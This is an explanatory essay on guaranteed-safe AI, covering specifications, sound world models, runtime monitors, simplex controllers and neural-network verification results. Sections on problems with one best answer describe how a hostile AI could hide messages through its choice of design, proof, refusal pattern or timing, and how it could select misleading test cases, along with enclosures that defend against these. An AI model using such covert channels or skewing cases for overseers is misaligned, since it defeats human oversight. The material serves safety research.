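People are poor at checking specifications by reading them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, a set of temporal-logic constraints for a player in a simple game of capture the flag. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep the player out of harm and let it complete its task, and on average they were right 45% of the time. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023), in *Little Tricky Logic*, found misconceptions about temporal logic among researchers as well as learners. These results weaken the common argument that formal specifications are useful because anyone can inspect them, since a member state gains little from an open specification if its experts misread it.

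Auditors do better judging concrete cases than formulas. For the grid, a program could search for days that satisfy the third draft but look as bad as possible, and would soon find one in which the whole city has power for one second in every four minutes. Auditors could see that something is wrong without understanding the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, much as TiCoder does for programs. Ammann's programme also calls for tools that expose hidden assumptions. The method's weakness is that auditors see only the cases the search finds. An untrusted AI choosing the cases could leave out the damaging ones, so a consortium would want several independent tools and some auditors paid for finding failures.

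Finding the gaps is a job for experts. Engineers can also work out what it would cost to move from one failed day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, but the people who would pay for the change and live with the outages have the better claim to decide how many blackouts are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set such limits by collective deliberation. Ammann also proposes research into bargaining methods for combining the preferences of groups that disagree.

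Member states can settle disagreements about numerical limits fairly easily by adopting the strictest one, though it is also the most difficult to meet. A proof that failures happen on at most one day in 100,000 also satisfies a member that asked for one in 10,000. Disagreements about what counts as a failure are harder to resolve, because no single definition is the strictest in every respect.

### Problems with only one best answer

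Even a good specification usually leaves the AI some choice, and a hostile AI could use that choice to send a message. If *k* designs satisfy the specification equally well, choosing among them can convey log₂ *k* bits. For example, a protective mask with 1,000 small details, each with two acceptable options, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable designs, so the choice can carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text.

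In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, David Dalrymple proposes to remove the AI's choice. The AI would sit in a sealed enclosure and receive only problems that have one provably best answer. For the mask, people would specify the cost, weight and filtering efficiency, and a ranked list of perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest surface and the most uniform curvature. As in alphabetical order, each tiebreaker would matter only between designs that tied on all the earlier ones. Most of the tiebreakers would be there only to leave the AI nothing to decide. Along with its design, the AI would have to supply a proof that no other design ranks as high.

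The AI could then either give the one correct answer or refuse, so each problem would leak at most one bit. Over a thousand problems, the pattern of refusals could still leak a thousand bits. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that an AI could also signal through how long it takes to answer, though the enclosure could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time. Because a theorem can have many proofs, the AI could also send information through its choice of proof. A careful laboratory would therefore show the proof only to the checker, not to people.

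Proving uniqueness also takes a lot of work, because it means comparing a mask with every possible alternative rather than just checking that it meets the requirements. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore suggests a compromise of capping how much information the AI's choice can carry, without forcing it to zero. Uniqueness also doesn't correct mistakes in the specification. If the specification doesn't exclude toxic materials, the one best mask may be toxic.

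Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify in this way generate roughly 5 to 12% of GDP. He gave this personal estimate in conversation, without a calculation, and it describes what would be possible in principle, given enough time to write the specifications. He calls the restriction severe, since unrestricted AI could do far more.

### The harms that nobody can define

Many of the harms people fear most from advanced AI have no adequate formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world. Forbidding advice the AI *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, so people will disagree about borderline cases no matter how much they know.

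Manipulation is even harder to specify. A rule against changing people's decisions would forbid useful advice, and a rule against false statements would miss manipulation by selected truths. The formula of Richens and colleagues doesn't help much, because it takes the person's preferences as given, and a skilled manipulator changes them. The result may be a disaster by the victim's original preferences but a success by the new ones. Someone has to choose which preferences count, and a rule that always favours the earlier ones would also forbid good teaching, which can change what students want.

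Designers could fall back on a measurable stand-in for harm, or train a neural network to recognise harm from examples and use its output in the formula. The proof would then show only that the stand-in never signals danger. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in which tracks harm well in ordinary use can fail once a capable system optimises against it, because optimisation will lead the system to cases where the stand-in doesn't match actual harm.

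*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that formally specifying safety for chatbots appears intractable. It argues that narrow uses need only narrow specifications, and that many valuable uses are narrow, including managing power grids and supply chains. Narrow specifications can also help against broad dangers. Dalrymple gives the example of an automated factory for protective equipment. Proving that a genetic sequence is harmless is very hard, but the factory's designers need to prove only that the factory makes masks and nothing else, and masks protect people against many diseases.

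This is a good argument for building such systems, but it doesn't support the larger claim that advanced AI in general needs guarantees and can have them. A commenter who attended the workshop where the framework paper took shape fairly complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they defend its feasibility, and about frontier AI when they explain its importance. If Dalrymple's estimate is roughly right, problems with a single best answer leave out about nine-tenths of the economy. Allowing more than one acceptable answer would bring in many more tasks, such as writing software to a full specification, but it would also give a hostile AI room to hide messages. It would still exclude conversation, advice, teaching, persuasion and open-ended research, which are much of what people use general-purpose AI for.

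For now, people can specify only some of the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes this behaviour as only partially specified, since agents interpret ambiguous requests in changing surroundings. Nobody can yet write a complete specification for an agent that books travel, for example, but a gatekeeper could guarantee that it never spends more than 500 euros and never books a flight without the user's approval. The gatekeeper could not guarantee that the agent gave the user honest reasons for taking the trip.

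## Modelling the world in which the system acts

The controller of a power grid only issues commands, such as closing a switch or charging a battery. Blackouts also depend on cables, storms and customers, which a theorem about the controller's software doesn't cover. A proof about physical effects therefore needs a world model that includes them too. The model can be crude, provided that its errors only overstate the danger.

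### Sound but not exact

Suppose an AI decides how long to heat a tank of water that starts at 40°C and must never exceed 50°C. Engineers know that heating raises the temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C a minute but can't predict the rate more precisely. After *t* minutes, the temperature will be between 40 + 0.5*t* and 40 + 1.5*t*. The gatekeeper certifies a plan to heat the water for five minutes, because the temperature can reach 47.5°C at most. It rejects a seven-minute plan because the temperature could reach 50.5°C, even though it would probably end up near 47°C.

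This model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real tank can do, and possibly more. Let *R* be the set of temperature histories the real tank can produce, *M* the set the model allows, and *S* the set of histories that stay within the limit. The gatekeeper proves that *M* lies inside *S*. If the model is sound, *R* lies inside *M*, so *R* lies inside *S*. *M* does not need to be close to *R* for this argument to hold. A looser model only makes the gatekeeper refuse more often. With a range of 0 to 3°C a minute, for example, the longest run it could certify would drop from 6 minutes 40 seconds to 3 minutes 20 seconds.

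A model that looks more exact can be more dangerous. If the engineers had used their best guess of 1°C a minute, the model would have predicted 47°C after seven minutes, and the gatekeeper would have certified a run that might overheat the tank. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also distinguishes accuracy from exactness. For the tank, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50°C can be accurate without giving the exact temperature.

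Physics sometimes supplies the range. If the tank holds 1,000 litres and a circuit breaker limits the heater to 105 kilowatts, the heater delivers at most 6,300 kilojoules a minute. Warming that much water by one degree takes about 4,200 kilojoules, so the average temperature can't rise faster than 1.5°C a minute. The engineers need to know that the tank is full and that something keeps the water well mixed, but not how the water circulates.

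### Ranges and sets of probabilities

A range doesn't show which values are likely. Suppose the engineers also know that, over many runs, all rates between 0.5 and 1.5°C a minute are equally common. They still can't tell whether seven minutes is almost certainly safe, because the risk also depends on how the rates in different minutes are related. The temperature would pass 50°C only if the rate averaged more than 10/7, or about 1.43°C a minute. If each minute's rate is independent of the others, the chance of that is about 1.6 in a million. But if the rate stays the same throughout each run, perhaps because it depends on that day's supply voltage, the chance is 1 in 14. Both cases fit what the engineers know, but the risk is about 46,000 times higher in the second.

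One solution, called imprecise probability, is to keep every probability distribution that fits the evidence and prove a bound that holds for all of them. Here the worst-case probability of overheating is 1 in 7. To see why, let *p* be the fraction of runs that overheat. In any given minute, the top fraction *p* of the rates averages 1.5 − *p*/2, so the overheating runs can't average more than that. But they have to average at least 10/7, so *p*/2 is at most 1/14 and *p* is at most 1/7.

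A Bayesian would instead assign a weight to each possibility and average the risk. Giving equal weight to independent rates and constant rates produces a risk of about 1 in 28. That may be a reasonable basis for a bet, but it isn't a guarantee, because the risk is twice as high if the rates are constant. Ammann's plan for the British programme calls for models that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, the second being the kind nobody can put odds on. A grid model might give a probability for a sensor failure but only a range for anything an attacker can choose. Some researchers would have an AI learn the probabilities from data, which adds the risk that it learns them wrongly.

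### When the model is wrong

Now suppose the tank is only 60% full, so the water actually heats at 2.5°C a minute. The proof that five minutes is safe is still valid, but its assumption about the heating rate is false. The water passes 50°C after four minutes and reaches 52.5°C after five.

A runtime monitor can prevent this. After one minute it reads 42.5°C, but the model allows at most 41.5°C. Whatever made the model fail, the monitor responds by handing the tank over to a backup controller, which turns off the heater.

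The monitor makes the assumptions much easier to satisfy, though the guarantee still depends on some. Without it, a five-minute run stays within the limit only if the water heats by an average of 2°C a minute or less. Suppose the monitor checks the temperature every minute and the backup can stop the heating immediately. If the fourth reading still agrees with the model, the water is at 46°C or below, so it can overheat in the last minute only by gaining more than 4°C. Earlier readings leave more room. The run is therefore safe at any rate up to 4°C a minute, provided the thermometer and the switch work. If the thermometer shows only half of the true rise, a rate of 2.5°C a minute looks like 1.25°C, and the monitor won't trigger the backup.

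### The simplex architecture

Control engineers have a more general version of this arrangement, called the simplex architecture. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, the system normally runs under a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified, such as a neural network or even a human pilot. A monitor watches for imminent violations of the safety limits and switches to a verified backup controller in time to prevent them.

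The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still prevent overheating. If the backup needs up to a minute to stop the heating, the water could warm by another 1.5°C in that time, so the backup can keep it from passing 50°C only by taking over at 48.5°C or below. The monitor therefore lets the AI heat for another minute only if the water is at 47°C or below, and otherwise switches to the backup. Each minute under the AI's control then ends at 48.5°C or below, when the backup can still prevent overheating. By induction, checking no more than two minutes ahead is enough to ensure that the tank never overheats, however long the AI runs it.

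This is a good answer to Dickson's objection that guarantees about physical systems will hold only for short periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a version of it, pointing out that a series of short checks can protect a system indefinitely. Verifying that the system remains recoverable is also easier than verifying everything the AI might do. But the argument requires a safe state that the backup can return the system to. A heater has one because it can be switched off, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

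*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance either. Instead, the monitor checks at each step whether the backup would have a safe plan to follow after the AI's next command. If it would, the monitor allows the command and stores the plan. If not, the monitor carries out the last plan it stored. In one case study, this design provably prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

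*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) took the idea from simulation to physical hardware. It uses several backup controllers, each able to recover the system from a different set of states, so together they let the main controller operate more freely. In three runs, the system stayed less than a metre to the side of its path, as the safety limit required. Three clean runs are weak evidence by themselves, since they can't rule out a failure rate of 60%. The more useful finding is that the hardware behaved in ways the model had left out. The method had worked as expected in simulation, but on the real machine the researchers had to change how far ahead it predicted to add a safety margin. Running the machine therefore showed that their original model was not a sound over-approximation.

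Simplex designs are attractive mainly because complete verification is so hard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends them as a practical complement to verification, particularly where nobody can completely verify a realistic system with learned components.

### A common language for models

A model of a single tank fits on one line, but a model of a supply chain has to combine different kinds of mathematics. Differential equations describe liquid levels, state machines describe whether a lorry is loading or driving, and probability describes breakdowns. Specialists in each have their own notation and software. The British programme's goal is a single language that can express all three and connect them.

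One candidate is an extended form of Petri net, which Ink & Switch's *SDCPNs* describes in the programme's public notebook. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens sit in circles called places and record the state of a system. Events called transitions remove tokens from some places and add them to others. In the extended form, tokens carry data, events happen after random delays, and quantities such as temperature change continuously. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR developed this form in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by testing.

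Even the basic form can expose serious design errors. In an example from Ink & Switch, a supplier refills a customer's nitrogen tank each time the customer has used eight units. But nitrogen also evaporates, so the tank can run dry before the customer has used eight units. The customer then can't use any more, so the supplier never sends a tanker and the production line stops for good. Software can find this error by listing every state the net can reach. Any state not on the list is impossible in the model, whatever the timing.

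Adding time shows that the tanker can also arrive too late. In a later version, two customers share a tanker, and one orders when 16 units remain, enough for about 17 hours at the average rate of loss. If the tanker has just left for the other customer, the delivery could take 19 hours: 9 for the tanker to get to the other customer, 4 to return and 6 to reach the first.

The strongest checks stop working once the model includes continuous quantities, because the software can no longer list every state. Ink & Switch calls extending formal guarantees to such models "an open research problem". Engineers can still run simulations, including methods designed for very rare events, but these give estimates rather than proofs. The most detailed gas model also assumes that customers always draw gas at the contracted rate. Real customers don't, so even a complete proof about this model wouldn't cover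 them unless someone replaced the fixed rate with a range.

### Proving the parts separately

Large models also have too many states to check all at once. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, but only 200 states if engineers can examine them separately. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this possible. Each component gets a contract that requires it to provide a guarantee *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption *A*. Engineers prove that each component meets its contract, then check that its assumption follows from the other components' guarantees.

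The method can miss failures when components depend on each other. Suppose a heater keeps its power constant by drawing more current when the voltage drops. Its contract guarantees that it will draw at most 480 amps if the voltage is at least 220 volts. The power supply's contract guarantees at least 220 volts if the heater draws at most 480 amps. If the voltage falls to 180 volts and the current rises to 580 amps, neither component has broken its contract, because each contract's assumption is false. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines a run of the system as satisfying a contract whenever "if *A*, then *G*" is true, which includes any run where the assumption *A* is false, even if the guarantee *G* fails.

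Engineers can close this gap by showing that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each component maintains its guarantee for one time step longer than its assumption has held. Neither component can then be the first to fail, so neither ever fails. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020) note that designing contracts is much harder than using them, especially when the dependence is circular. They present a method for designing such contracts for networks of linear systems in which every part may affect every other.

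In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple describes how this reasoning could support models of whole industries. The world model would be a set of scientific assumptions rather than a simulator that predicts what will happen. An AI could use these assumptions to prove claims such as "the probability of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1%". People would only have to audit the assumptions, however complicated the proofs became. Dalrymple thinks this is feasible because the best scientific theories are short, even though the best engineering designs are very complex.

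Neural networks could help with such proofs without anyone having to trust them. For example, a network might propose a solution to a differential equation, and a checker could measure how closely it fits. Dalrymple calls this check very easy, but a proposed solution can nearly fit the equation and still be far from the true one. In the equation *x*′ = 10*x*, *x* grows at a rate of ten times its own value. A proposed solution that misses the required growth rate by only 0.001 throughout can be off by 2.2 after one unit of time. The proof also has to show that errors don't grow like this.

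### What exists so far

Engineers can already use simplex designs, contracts and Petri nets. Petrinaut, the programme's open-source Petri net editor, works now, and *ScenicProver* can estimate how likely a system with learned components is to satisfy a contract. The theory that would combine all these methods is much less advanced.

The programme's main framework is the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), a general account of how to build systems from smaller parts. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) presented an early version. In April 2026, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) addressed the important problem of combining stability proofs for separate parts into a proof for the connected system. Work on the framework was still under way in late August, when Nachmany presented an extension at a seminar, in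 *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (2026).

A full account was due in September 2026. Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by the mathematician John Baez, said that David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" explaining how everything fits together. Dalrymple repeated the September date in the summer. As of early December, there is no sign that it has come out. A delay of a few months is weak evidence about whether the theory works, but it means outsiders can't yet judge the most ambitious part of the plan. Dalrymple said in the interview that this part of the programme is "all theory" for now, but expects useful tools by the end of 2027.

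### Can anyone build a good enough model?

Dickson doubts that better tools will solve the underlying problem. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Self-driving cars have attracted huge investment, yet none comes with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson thinks the most worrying threats are much harder to model. Precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

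The simulation would also need data that nobody has. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes and still not show what every molecule was doing.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model must still convince everyone else that the model matches reality. In Hatfield-Dodds's words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds is especially scathing about proving that DNA is safe for humans, estimating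 that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Ammann's main reply is that a model has to be sound but doesn't have to be precise or complete. This largely answers Dickson's point about data, since the engineers can bound the temperature of the tank without knowing the position of any water molecule. The reply doesn't answer the point about symbols, because no proof can show that the model is sound. Somebody has to measure the tank, inspect the breaker and check that nobody has drained the water. This is ordinary engineering for a well-understood machine, but nobody yet knows which measurements would be enough for a new virus.

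Ammann also argues that a simple model can often replace a detailed one. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on its bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat many human players. But a robot can misjudge some shots and still win most of its games. Ammann concedes that the springs had no certified error bound, so the example shows that a crude model can be useful but not that it can be sound.

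Hatfield-Dodds is right that the framework moves the problem, but moving it can still help. In the tank example, it replaces the question of whether to trust the AI with whether the water can heat faster than 1.5°C a minute, which people can answer without understanding the AI. Ammann adds that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that with this one they are at least written down. Threat modelling is less of an alternative to the framework than Hatfield-Dodds suggests, because engineers need it to find those assumptions. An assumption can still be false after it is written down. For example, testers may assume that a model is sealed off, but Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had let models under test reach real outside systems.

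Runtime monitors are Ammann's second line of defence. They work well for heaters and other systems that fail slowly enough to be corrected, but are much less useful when the harm is fast or irreversible. A monitor can shut down a DNA synthesiser after detecting that the model was wrong, but it can't contain a pathogen that has already left the facility.

Ammann's boldest reply is that scientists wouldn't have to simulate a body to guarantee that a virus can't infect people. They could check each protein that the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus into a cell. They would need to model only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. Because the check is an over-approximation, it would also reject some harmless or useful sequences, including some gene therapies.

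This is a much smaller task than the one Dickson describes, but it's still far beyond current science, and Ammann acknowledges that the wider plan is too hard for now. The check would be sound only if the list of human proteins were complete, including rare variants, and the model never missed a dangerous interaction. It would also cover only one way DNA can cause harm, since a sequence might instead encode a toxin or make an existing bacterium resistant to antibiotics. A guarantee that a machine will never make any sequence on a fixed list needs no model of the body, but it offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

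AI could reduce the work of building models. Ammann suggests training narrow AI systems to draft parts of a model and look for contradictions, while people audit the result. Dickson replies that an AI able to solve the hardest modelling problems might already be dangerous. This seems too pessimistic for industrial systems, because engineers already understand most of the equations. But even a very capable AI can't work out from a textbook how fast a particular tank heats up. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the assumptions with AI's help. A consortium would be well placed to organise this work, because many countries could reuse a good model of a power grid, and no single company has all the data.

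Ammann accepts that the approach suits only some fields. It works best where the science is solid and small errors don't grow chaotically. It works poorly for problems that depend on what particular people decide to do, unless their choices average out. A grid operator can't predict when one household will boil a kettle, but can predict the demand of a million households quite accurately if they act independently. A sound model of the grid also has to allow for times when they don't, such as half-time in a cup final, when hundreds of thousands of people may put the kettle on within the same few minutes.

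## Proving properties of neural networks

A sound over-approximation can describe a neural network, just as it can describe a power grid or a water tank. Once training ends, the weights are fixed numbers, so a program can calculate a range that contains every output the network could produce for inputs in a given region. If every output in that range is acceptable, the network is safe on that region. The main difficulty is that the calculated range is often much wider than the real one.

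### Bounding two neurons by hand

Consider a tiny network with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Suppose someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 3.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 4. That range is too wide to prove the claim, even though the real maximum is only 2. If both sums are positive, *x*₂ cancels out and the output is 2*x*₁, which is at most 2. If only one sum is positive, the output equals that sum, which is also at most 2. The interval method gives 4 because it adds the maximums of the two units, even though one unit reaches 2 only when *x*₂ is 1 and the other only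 when *x*₂ is −1.

Splitting the region helps. If *x*₂ is between 0 and 1, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 2 and *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 1, so the output is at most 3. If *x*₂ is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap and the total is the same. The two halves cover every input, so the claim is proved. Finer splits lower the limit further, but slowly. Cutting the range of *x*₂ into strips of width *w* proves a limit of 2 + *w*, so proving a limit of 2.1 takes 20 strips, and no number of strips proves a limit of exactly 2.

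Better verifiers track how each unit depends on the inputs. For any *z* between −2 and 2, ReLU(*z*) is at most *z*/2 + 1, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Adding the lines for the two units cancels *x*₂ and leaves *x*₁ + 2. This proves that the output is at most 3 without any splitting.

A verifier can also split on the units, treating positive and negative sums as separate cases. In each of the four cases the output follows a simple formula: 2*x*₁, *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂ or 0. None of these can exceed 2, so this method finds the exact maximum.

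### Why the number of cases can explode

Two units produce four cases, and *n* units can produce up to 2ⁿ. A network with 300 units could have about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases individually because they stop splitting a group once the bounds prove the claim for the whole group. Many units also keep the same sign throughout a small region. If *x*₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and *x*₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1, both sums are always positive, so a single case covers the whole region. This is why verifiers do best on questions about small changes to one particular input.

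A method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the variables *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 for true or 0 for false. ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so one unit can test whether at least one of them is true. A network with one unit for each such condition can test a proposed solution to the puzzle. Some input passes every test exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answers, and every known method takes exponentially long on the worst puzzles.

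The worst puzzles may be rare, though. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 randomly generated puzzles of this kind, the largest with 100 statements, under an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

### The 2026 competition

The annual competition is the best available measure of what verifiers can do. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 the main track had 24 sets, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Each question gives a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The tool has to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or find an input there that breaks it. The time limit averaged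 141 seconds per question.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses straight-line bounds like the one above and runs them on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip also used to train AI models. The α in its name refers to the slopes of some of the lines, which the program adjusts to tighten the final bound. The β refers to a way of using the information from each split. For example, if the program is examining the case where *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive, that fact should improve all the other bounds too.

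| What the networks do | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify users' sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Plan power flows on a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 min (average) | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognise small pictures (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
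| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognise large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the sets. Verification of the aircraft problems has improved greatly. It originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The power networks predict how generators should run to meet a given demand. The verifier checks whether a small change in demand could make the prediction break a limit, such as the maximum load on a line, by more than a set tolerance. A consortium would want to check something similar for a grid controller.

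A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about one two-thousandth as many weights as VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN failed to settle more than a third of the questions about them. This is partly because α,β-CROWN's own developers, who proposed the questions, had removed the easy ones and chosen a shorter time limit. But transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and such products are harder to bound than sums. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set of questions can't reliably expose false proofs, because it leaves out most cases with a known counterexample.

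The overall score of 94% is for problems that researchers proposed with existing tools in mind, not for all the questions engineers might ask. Most of these problems concern small changes to one input. In a typical one, every colour value in a picture may change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, a single proof covers up to 10²¹⁴⁷ variations, far more than anyone could test. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures of that size, and the proof doesn't apply to a photograph of the same object from another angle.

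The proof for the sentence classifiers, which detect when users ask a chatbot whether it is human or ask for medical advice, also leaves a gap. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers. If the language model maps a rewording to numbers outside the region the proof covers, the guarantee does not apply. Some counterexamples may also be harmless, because the numbers that the network misclassifies might not correspond to any sentence.

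Verifiers themselves have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run real networks. A consortium would therefore want each tool to output a proof certificate that a simple checker can confirm. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal, but the competition doesn't require it yet.

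### Verifying parts of language models

Companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but by 2025 the largest openly published models had about a trillion weights, some 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Nobody has verified a useful property of an entire model that large, but in 2026 researchers proved limits on parts of much smaller language models.

Researchers use simplified networks to understand language models. Each network imitates one part of a model, and people can label its units with concepts such as "pathogen". A safety auditor who relies on these labels needs to know that the imitation stays accurate. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on the imitation's error at every layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for regions around given sentences. They report that the method also works on imitations of parts of Llama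 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights.

Each of these proofs covers a single layer. They can be joined only if every output one layer can produce lies inside the region that the next layer's proof covers, as with the contracts between a heater and its power supply. At one layer of GPT-2, the region was still about five times too small. Calculating bounds through the whole model at once doesn't work either, because the bounds become too loose to be useful.

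Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to draw on. Earlier research had described two heads in GPT-2's first layer as both spotting repeated names. Zhang and colleagues checked whether small changes to the numbers representing a sentence could shift each head's focus. For the smallest changes they tried, they proved that one head kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one. Looking at one input at a time would not have revealed how fragile the second head was.

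Results for deeper layers are weaker. In a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, the method certified 41% of cases, while an intensive search found no failures in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The calculation also estimates part of the error by sampling and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor. Sampling can miss the worst case, so the results are not proofs in the strict sense, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as sound. The changes covered are also tiny, at 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of a single word or word fragment. No other sentence falls within that range, so the certificate doesn't show what happens when a user rephrases a request.

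### Certificates for controllers

A controller acts thousands of times, and ranges that grow a little at each step soon become useless. A neural certificate gets around this with a condition on a single step that implies a result for all time. One kind is the Lyapunov function, *V*, which assigns a number to every state of the system. It must meet three conditions:

- *V* is zero at the target state.
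- *V* is positive at every other state.
- Every step from any other state makes *V* smaller.

*V* is like the height of a ball in a bowl. It can never rise above its starting value, and if *V* and the system's motion are continuous and the region is bounded, the system settles at the target.

Suppose a controller moves a system from (*x*, *y*) to (*x*/2 + *y*, *y*/2), and the target is (0, 0). Then *V* = |*x*| + 4|*y*| works, because after one step it is at most |*x*|/2 + 3|*y*|, which is no more than three quarters of its old value. Since |*x*| equals ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and likewise for |*y*|, this *V* is a neural network with four units. The distance to the target wouldn't work as *V* because it can grow. For example, the point (0, 1) moves to (1, ½), which is further away.

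For more complicated systems, a computer can learn *V*. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to meet the conditions at a sample of states, then passes it to a verifier. The verifier either proves that the conditions hold everywhere in the region or returns a state where they fail, which is added to the sample for the next round of training.

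If chance affects the system, a supermartingale, which is a function *V* of the system's state, can bound the probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state. *V* must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. That probability is then at most the starting value of *V*. This is because, if the system is stopped as soon as it becomes unsafe, *V* is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe and at least 0 in the rest. The average of *V* is therefore at least the probability of becoming unsafe, and it can't have risen above the starting value.

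For example, suppose a robot near a cliff moves one step each second, away from the edge with probability 2/3 and towards it with probability 1/3. Let *V* be 1/2ᵈ, where *d* is the number of steps to the edge. A step towards the edge doubles *V* and a step away halves it, so the average stays the same: ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × ½ = 1. If the robot starts ten steps away, the chance that it ever falls is at most 1 in 1,024, however long it walks. A limit on the risk per step could not show this, because the total risk it allows would grow with every step.

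Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained networks to act as certificates of this type in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022). Their certificates also guarantee that the system reaches its goal with at least a chosen probability, and they demonstrated the method on three control tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) combined controllers with these guarantees to carry out longer tasks, with a bound for the whole sequence.

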